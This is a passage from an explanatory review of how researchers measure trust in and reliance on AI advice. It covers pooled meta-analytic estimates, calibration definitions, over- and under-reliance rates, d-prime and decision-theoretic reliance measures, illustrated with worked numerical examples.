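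Robust variance estimation avoids the need to know r. The analyst groups effects by study and bases the standard error on how much the studies' combined deviations from the average vary. Suppose one study contributes five effects of 0.1, and two other studies contribute one effect each, 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights, the average of the seven effects is 0.20. Treating them as seven independent results gives a standard error of 0.065. The robust method first adds up the deviations within each study, which gives −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With a common correction for the number of studies,

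standard error = √((0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²) × 3/2) / 7 = 0.11

Three studies are far too few for this method in practice, and even with a dozen or two, analysts need further small-sample corrections. The analysis on the page *Descriptive Statistics* applied the method to 440 effects from 172 studies and found an overall d of −0.21 (standard error 0.04). The variance among effects within the same article (0.14) was slightly larger than the variance between articles (0.11). Effects can therefore vary as much across the outcomes, tasks and conditions within one article as they do between articles.

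Robust standard errors give a valid margin of error, but they do not solve the problem of mixing ratings and behavior. In the example, the average is still 0.20 and still depends on how many effects of each type the studies happened to report, so it may not describe either type.

### Path models

Another approach is to model attitudes and behavior as a sequence in which an antecedent changes attitudes and attitudes change behavior. The analyst pools each correlation separately and then fits a path model to the pooled correlations, a method called meta-analytic structural equation modeling.

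Yu's averages are enough for a rough version. Performance correlates at 0.28 with attitude and 0.14 with behavior, and attitude correlates at 0.26 with behavior. With performance held constant, the path from attitude to behavior is

(0.26 − 0.28 × 0.14) / (1 − 0.28²) = 0.24

The indirect link from performance to behavior through attitude is 0.28 × 0.24 = 0.07, half of the total link of 0.14. For AI versus human, the same calculation gives 0.02 out of 0.47, so attitude would explain almost none of that effect on behavior. A pooled average of 0.24 or 0.28 can't show this difference between the two antecedents.

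These results are fragile because the three correlations come from different sets of studies. The 95% interval for the correlation between attitude and behavior runs from 0.04 to 0.48, so attitude could explain anywhere from none to nearly all of the link between performance and behavior. The model also assumes that trust causes behavior, but people may come to trust a system more because they use it a lot, which would produce the same correlations.

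Published path models often don't include behavior. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 40 studies and found that perceived usefulness and expected performance affected the intention to use AI through trust and attitudes. This supports the first part of the sequence but doesn't show whether people act on their intentions.

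A single experiment can test the whole sequence from design features to trust to reliance, with the advantage that all the correlations come from the same people. *Personalized to Persuade* varied how warm an AI system was and how far it tailored its answers to the user's situation, then tested whether these features affected reliance through trust. It found no evidence that they did, although trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. The share of participants who switched from approval to rejection after talking to the AI was similar in every version (38% to 44%), so the design features changed behavior little, which left little for trust to explain.

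### When a broad average is good enough

Despite these problems, a mixed average is sometimes the better choice, even for someone who cares only about behavior. Suppose a hospital wants to know how much a more accurate diagnostic aid would change what its radiographers do, and only four behavioral studies exist. Their average has a standard error of 0.10. Adding many questionnaire studies reduces the standard error to 0.04 but biases the estimate by the questionnaires' share of the weight times the difference between the two true averages. If that share is 80%, the mixed average has the smaller expected squared error as long as

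(0.8 × difference)² + 0.04² < 0.10²

This holds for differences up to about 0.11. If attitudes and behavior respond almost alike, the hospital should use all the studies.

Four behavioral studies can't show that the difference is so small, because their standard error of 0.10 is nearly as large as the difference itself. A multivariate model is a reasonable compromise because it uses the attitude results to the extent that the two kinds of effect have been correlated in other studies.

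Splitting the data too eagerly can also mislead. Many trust scales mix attitudes with intentions, so sorting them by type is partly arbitrary. Every extra comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't there, and small groups of studies produce the most extreme averages. An analyst who splits 30 antecedents by four types of measure will almost certainly find some large differences by chance.

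Yu's average of 0.24 is a fair summary for a developer who wants to know whether better performance generally goes with more favorable responses to AI, since the attitude, intention and behavioral averages are all positive and mixing them adds little to the variance. The developer would still need to know that about 60% of the participants were in attitude studies, and that the behavioral average was 0.14. The average of −0.01 for age is not a useful summary, because it combines a small negative link with ratings and a small positive link with behavior, and so depends almost entirely on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run.

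## What the measures can show about calibration

A pooled correlation between an AI system's performance and people's trust can tell a developer whether people trust better systems more. It can't tell her whether they trust a particular system the right amount. Researchers call the right amount of trust calibrated, but they use the word for at least three different matches:

| Term | What has to match |
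|---|---|
| Calibrated belief | how often a person thinks the system is right, and how often it is right |
| Calibrated use | how often she uses or follows the system, and how often it is right |
| Appropriate reliance | each decision to follow or override the system, and whether the system was right that time |

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) defines calibration as the match between perceived and actual capability, or calibrated belief. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) defines it as the accuracy of automation use, which is closer to appropriate reliance. A person can meet one standard and fail the other, so two studies can disagree about whether a design improved calibration even if their participants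 behaved identically.

### A rating of 5 and an accuracy of 80%

A trust scale alone cannot show overtrust, because its points are not percentages that can be compared with a system's accuracy. Suppose an operator rates her trust in a diagnostic aid at 5 out of 7, and the aid is right 80% of the time. Converting her rating to 71% would not show whether she trusts the aid too much, too little or about right. She may believe that the aid is right nine times in ten and still choose 5 because she never gives machines the highest ratings.

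Even on a scale that looks like a percentage, the same trust rating could be too high for one person and reasonable for another. Srinivasan and Thomason's first experiment used a trust scale from 0 to 10, and in two of its three versions the AI was right 71% of the time, so a rating of 7 would roughly match its accuracy. But without help, the doctors in the study were right 74% of the time, while the people answering science questions were right 67% of the time. The AI therefore had less to offer the doctors, and a 7 could be too high for them.

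Researchers can compare belief with accuracy if they ask for both in the same unit, for example "In how many of 100 cases will the aid be right?" An operator who answers 90 when the true figure is 80 overestimates the aid by 10 points. Three details matter here:

- Errors can cancel out. If one operator answers 60 and another answers 100, their average is exactly 80, although each is wrong by 20 points. Researchers should average the sizes of the errors as well as the answers.
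- The question has to specify which accuracy it means. The pressure alarm described earlier was right 81% of the time overall, but only 33% of the time when it sounded.
- People can only judge what they have seen. An aid with a true accuracy of 80% will be right in 14 or fewer of 20 cases about a fifth of the time. A participant who then estimates 70% has judged her own experience correctly.

In a more demanding test, the operator estimates the probability that the aid is right in each case, as weather forecasters do. If she is well calibrated, the aid will be right in about 90% of the cases where she said 90%, and in about 60% of those where she said 60%. But if the aid is right 80% of the time, she can be perfectly calibrated by saying "80%" every time, even if she has no idea which answers are wrong. None of the six studies of trust in AI that Fike and colleagues reviewed used this kind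 of analysis.

### Two people who follow an aid 80 times

Behavioral measures have the same loophole. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Dan follows it in 80 cases picked at random and gives the opposite answer in the other 20. Ella follows it in exactly the 80 cases where it is right. Finn always follows it.

| | Dan | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 | 80 | 80 |
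| Wrong advice followed | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Final answers that are right | 68 | 100 | 80 |

Dan and Ella both use the aid 80% of the time. They might also give it the same trust rating and estimate its accuracy at 80%. Their belief and use are calibrated, but only Ella relies on the aid appropriately.

Finn uses the aid more often than it is right, so by the standard of calibrated use he relies on it too much. Yet he gets 12 more answers right than Dan. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad should always follow the better source, because following it only as often as it is right means rejecting a lot of good advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, cite an example from Wang and colleagues in which automation is right 99% of the time and a person 50% of the time, so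 always relying on the automation would be appropriate. Calibrated use makes sense as the rough idea that people should use better systems more, but a use rate equal to the system's accuracy is a poor target.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and d-prime

Researchers can distinguish Dan from Ella if they know which advice was right. The simplest measures are two error rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

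under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

Dan's over-reliance rate is 16/20, or 80%, and his under-reliance rate is 16/80, or 20%. Both of Ella's rates are zero. Finn's are 100% and 0%.

The two rates add up to 100% for Dan, for Finn, and for anyone else who follows right and wrong advice equally often. Srinivasan and Thomason use the sum to measure total inappropriate reliance. A sum below 100% means that people reject wrong advice more often than right advice. The sum gives both rates equal weight, which may not suit a task in which one kind of mistake is much more common or more serious.

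A single score for appropriate reliance can be misleading. If Dan followed the aid in 90 random cases instead of 80, he would accept 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones. His appropriate reliance would rise from 68% to 74%, although he would still be choosing at random. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the higher scores are not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

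A measure from signal detection theory, d-prime (d′), separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to follow advice:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, as in the formula for compliance. Dan follows 80% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, so his d′ is 0. A person who follows 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a d′ of 1.28 − 0, or about 1.3. Someone who follows 98% of right advice and 78% of wrong advice has the same d′, because she distinguishes right advice from wrong equally well but is more willing to follow advice overall.

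The formula assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves with equal spread. It also fails at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers often add half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction, Ella gets a d′ of 4.5, but Finn gets 0.5 although he does not discriminate at all. The correction distorts his score because there were far fewer wrong answers than right ones.

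All these measures are imprecise when the aid gives few wrong answers. If an aid is right 80% of the time and each participant sees 20 cases, about four of those cases will have wrong answers. With four wrong answers, a participant's over-reliance rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

A person who never looks at the advice can score well on these measures, as she can on the agreement rate. If she and the aid are each right 80% of the time, independently, she will match 80% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. Her over- and under-reliance rates will both be 20%, and her d′ will be 1.7. If a researcher saw only her final answers, she would seem to be using the advice carefully.

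### Counting only changed and defended answers

Schemmer and colleagues solve this problem by recording the person's first answer and using only the cases where she and the AI disagreed:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A person who ignores the advice scores 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance, so the two scores together distinguish her from a careful user.

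In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions with 32 disagreements, the AI is right in 16 of the disagreements and the person's first answer is right in the other 16. Suppose she switches to the AI's answer 8 times. If the AI is right all 8 times, her relative AI reliance is 50%, her relative self-reliance is 100%, and she ends up with 88 right answers. If the AI is right 4 times and wrong 4 times, her relative AI reliance is 25%, her relative self-reliance is 75%, and she ends up with 80 right answers. Her switch rate is 25% in both cases.

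Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because an intervention can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations based on features of the case. But the group that saw examples had relative self-reliance 1 to 25 points lower than people who saw no explanation. The examples apparently made advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

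In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. For about half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
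| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Change in accuracy after advice | −1.6 points | +2.5 points |

The trust ratings showed no effect from the highlighting. The behavioral measures suggest that it helped people accept right advice (p = 0.05) without making them much worse at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.54). Without highlighting, people switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%, so they could barely tell the two apart. With highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%.

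Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply follow the AI more, because relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. This argument is weak, since self-reliance might have fallen by too little for the study to detect. By a rough calculation from the published tests, the gap between the two switch rates widened by 7 points, with a standard error of about 6. Better evidence is that the advice improved accuracy in the group with highlighting and reduced it in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

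The experiment also shows how hard it is to define calibrated belief in a laboratory. The AI was 86% accurate, but the team chose the 16 reviews so that its advice would be wrong in half of them. The team did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. A participant who estimated its accuracy at 50% would have been correct for those 16 reviews but would have underestimated how accurate the AI was in general.

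Many researchers instead classify final decisions only by whether the advice was right, as in 10 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. If a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same answer, and she keeps it, these researchers count over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced her. They consider it ethically important whether an AI led someone into a mistake or she would have made it alone. But leaving out these cases hides one kind of harm, since she might have caught her error on a second look if the AI had not agreed with her.

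Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to reach 100% on both measures. If an AI's mistakes have no recognizable pattern, people cannot tell which advice to reject. If the AI is also more accurate than they are, the best they can do is always follow it, and their relative self-reliance would then be 0%. The team therefore sets no fixed passing score and calls reliance appropriate if the person with the AI is more accurate than either alone.

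### The best decision a person could make

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose judging people by the odds they faced instead of by how each case turned out. If an operator follows advice that has a 95% chance of being right and the advice turns out to be wrong, her decision counts as a mistake in the over-reliance rate, even though it was sensible.

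Their comparison is an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. To see how this works, take the 100 questions with 32 disagreements again. Suppose careful study of the cases would sort the disagreements into 16 where the AI has a 75% chance of being right and 16 where it has a 25% chance. The person follows the AI in 24 of the 32, at random. Four scores describe her situation:

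| Score | Meaning | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | always using the more accurate of the two (here they are equal) | 80 |
| Benchmark | the ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI in 16 disagreements | 88 |
| Constrained benchmark | an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI in 24 disagreements, as she did | 84 |
| Actual score | what she achieved | 80 |

Guo and colleagues then divide what she missed into two parts:

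reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Here both are 4/8, or 50%. Half of the missed gain comes from following the AI too often, and half from following it in the wrong cases. If she had followed it in 16 randomly chosen disagreements, her reliance level would have been ideal, but she would still have got only 80 right, and the whole loss would have been discrimination loss. The ideal decision-maker scores only 75% on each of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, so 100% is an unfair standard.

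Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, because they needed help recognizing its mistakes.

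In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that always following it would have beaten nearly every group. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' own answers. Following the AI more often was mostly good in that task, but it would be dangerous to expect the same with a less accurate AI.

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a study in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. So asking for a first answer, which most of these measures require, may itself bring people closer to the right amount of reliance.

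The method covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where people often settle on something in between. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. If researchers calculate it directly from such data, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows all the answers, which inflates the benchmark. Guo and colleagues used this inflated benchmark as an upper bound in their main analysis and confirmed the conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar cases.

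### Can robot design correct poor calibration?

Hancock and colleagues concluded from their 2011 meta-analysis that changing a robot's design may reduce miscalibration of trust. Their pooled effects are a reason to think designers can raise or lower trust, but raising average trust does not necessarily make it match the robot's capabilities better.

Suppose a robot completes 80% of its tasks correctly. One operator thinks it completes 90%, and another thinks 60%. A friendlier voice raises both estimates by 10 points, to 100% and 70%. The first operator's error grows from 10 points to 20, and the second's shrinks from 20 to 10. Average trust has risen, but the average error is still 15 points. A meta-analyst would record a positive effect on trust and have no way to see that calibration had not improved.

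One of Hancock and colleagues' own examples shows the danger of treating low trust as a fault. The US military sent an armed robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Their distrust may have been well calibrated, and a design that raised their trust without fixing the malfunctions would have made things worse. Hancock and colleagues do say that researchers still need to compare people's perceptions with what robots can do.

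Their claim is a plausible hypothesis, and Carter and colleagues tested a version of it directly. They had 98 students classify ships seen through a simulated periscope, with spoken advice from an automated aid that was right half the time overall. The aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It appeared as a humanlike robot to some students and as a camera lens to others. It spoke in a monotone, in a tone that rose and fell regardless of whether the advice was right, or in a tone that fell when the advice was right and rose on the part that was wrong.

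The meaningful tone improved both trust ratings and how accurately people used the advice, while the humanlike face had no detectable effect on either. Design can therefore improve calibration if it signals when the machine is likely to fail. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because the tone in this experiment identified every mistake, and a real system that could detect all its mistakes could correct them.

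Trust ratings rose with the meaningful tone, although the aid was still right only half the time. The higher ratings were reasonable because advice with a built-in warning is more useful than the same advice without one. They would look like worse calibration if a rating were purely a judgment of accuracy.

### Why trusting people sometimes do worse

Yu found a correlation of −0.38 between trust in AI and people's task performance (95% interval −0.50 to −0.26). This estimate combines only four effects from two articles, with 1,218 participants in total, so it does not prove that people generally trust AI too much.

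In one of these, Buçinca and colleagues had people design nutritious meals with help from an AI. Those who trusted it more followed more of its incorrect predictions and did worse. In the other, Leichtmann and colleagues found that people with higher trust made more wrong classifications. Yu takes these results as a warning about overtrust, especially when AI gives less accurate advice, but says the results depend on the studies' context and design.

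The sign of a correlation between trust and performance depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own, and that those with high trust always follow the AI while those with low trust never do. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the high-trust group scores 80% and the low-trust group 70%, so the correlation is positive. If the researchers choose cases so that the AI is right only half the time, the high-trust group scores 50% and the correlation is negative, even though the people and their trust are the same. A pooled correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also codes the accuracy of the AI and of the people without it.

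Self-reports seem to track how much people follow advice better than whether they should follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported lower reliance. If the people who report the most reliance also check the evidence least, they will decide well when the AI is accurate but have little protection from its errors when it isn't.

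### After the AI makes mistakes

People's trust ratings usually fall when they see an AI make mistakes, but their reliance may fall less. The review by Fike and colleagues has thin evidence for this, because only one of its six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, participants' trust declined modestly after the errors. Their reliance declined less, and they continued to over-rely on the AI. This fits Patton and Wickens's finding that ratings respond to system reliability faster than dependence does.

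Researchers need to know an aid's new accuracy and the person's own before they can call persistent reliance a failure. An operator who is right 70% of the time by herself might see an aid get 80 of 100 cases right and then make one more mistake. The aid's record drops from 80% to 79%, so she should go on following it almost as before, and a sharp drop in her trust rating would be an overreaction. But if the aid's accuracy has really fallen to 60%, following it as before is over-reliance.

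When trust is lower, one kind of mistake can also replace another. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted fewer wrong diagnoses (over-reliance) but rejected more correct ones (under-reliance) when their trust was lower, and people answering science questions showed the same pattern. Across trust levels, trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at −0.74 to −0.90. The study did not manipulate trust, so differences in trust may not have caused either change.

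The ratings were still useful for deciding when to intervene. In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI explain its answer only when the user's last rating was below 5 out of 10, and give reasons why it might be wrong only when the rating was above 8. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% at low trust, and the reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% at high trust. Final accuracy improved in both situations, and showing the explanations all the time generally helped less. Using a trust scale this way requires data on how a particular group of users behaves at each rating, but a rating of 8 does not have to mean 80%. The team took its cut-offs of 5 and 8 from its first experiment.
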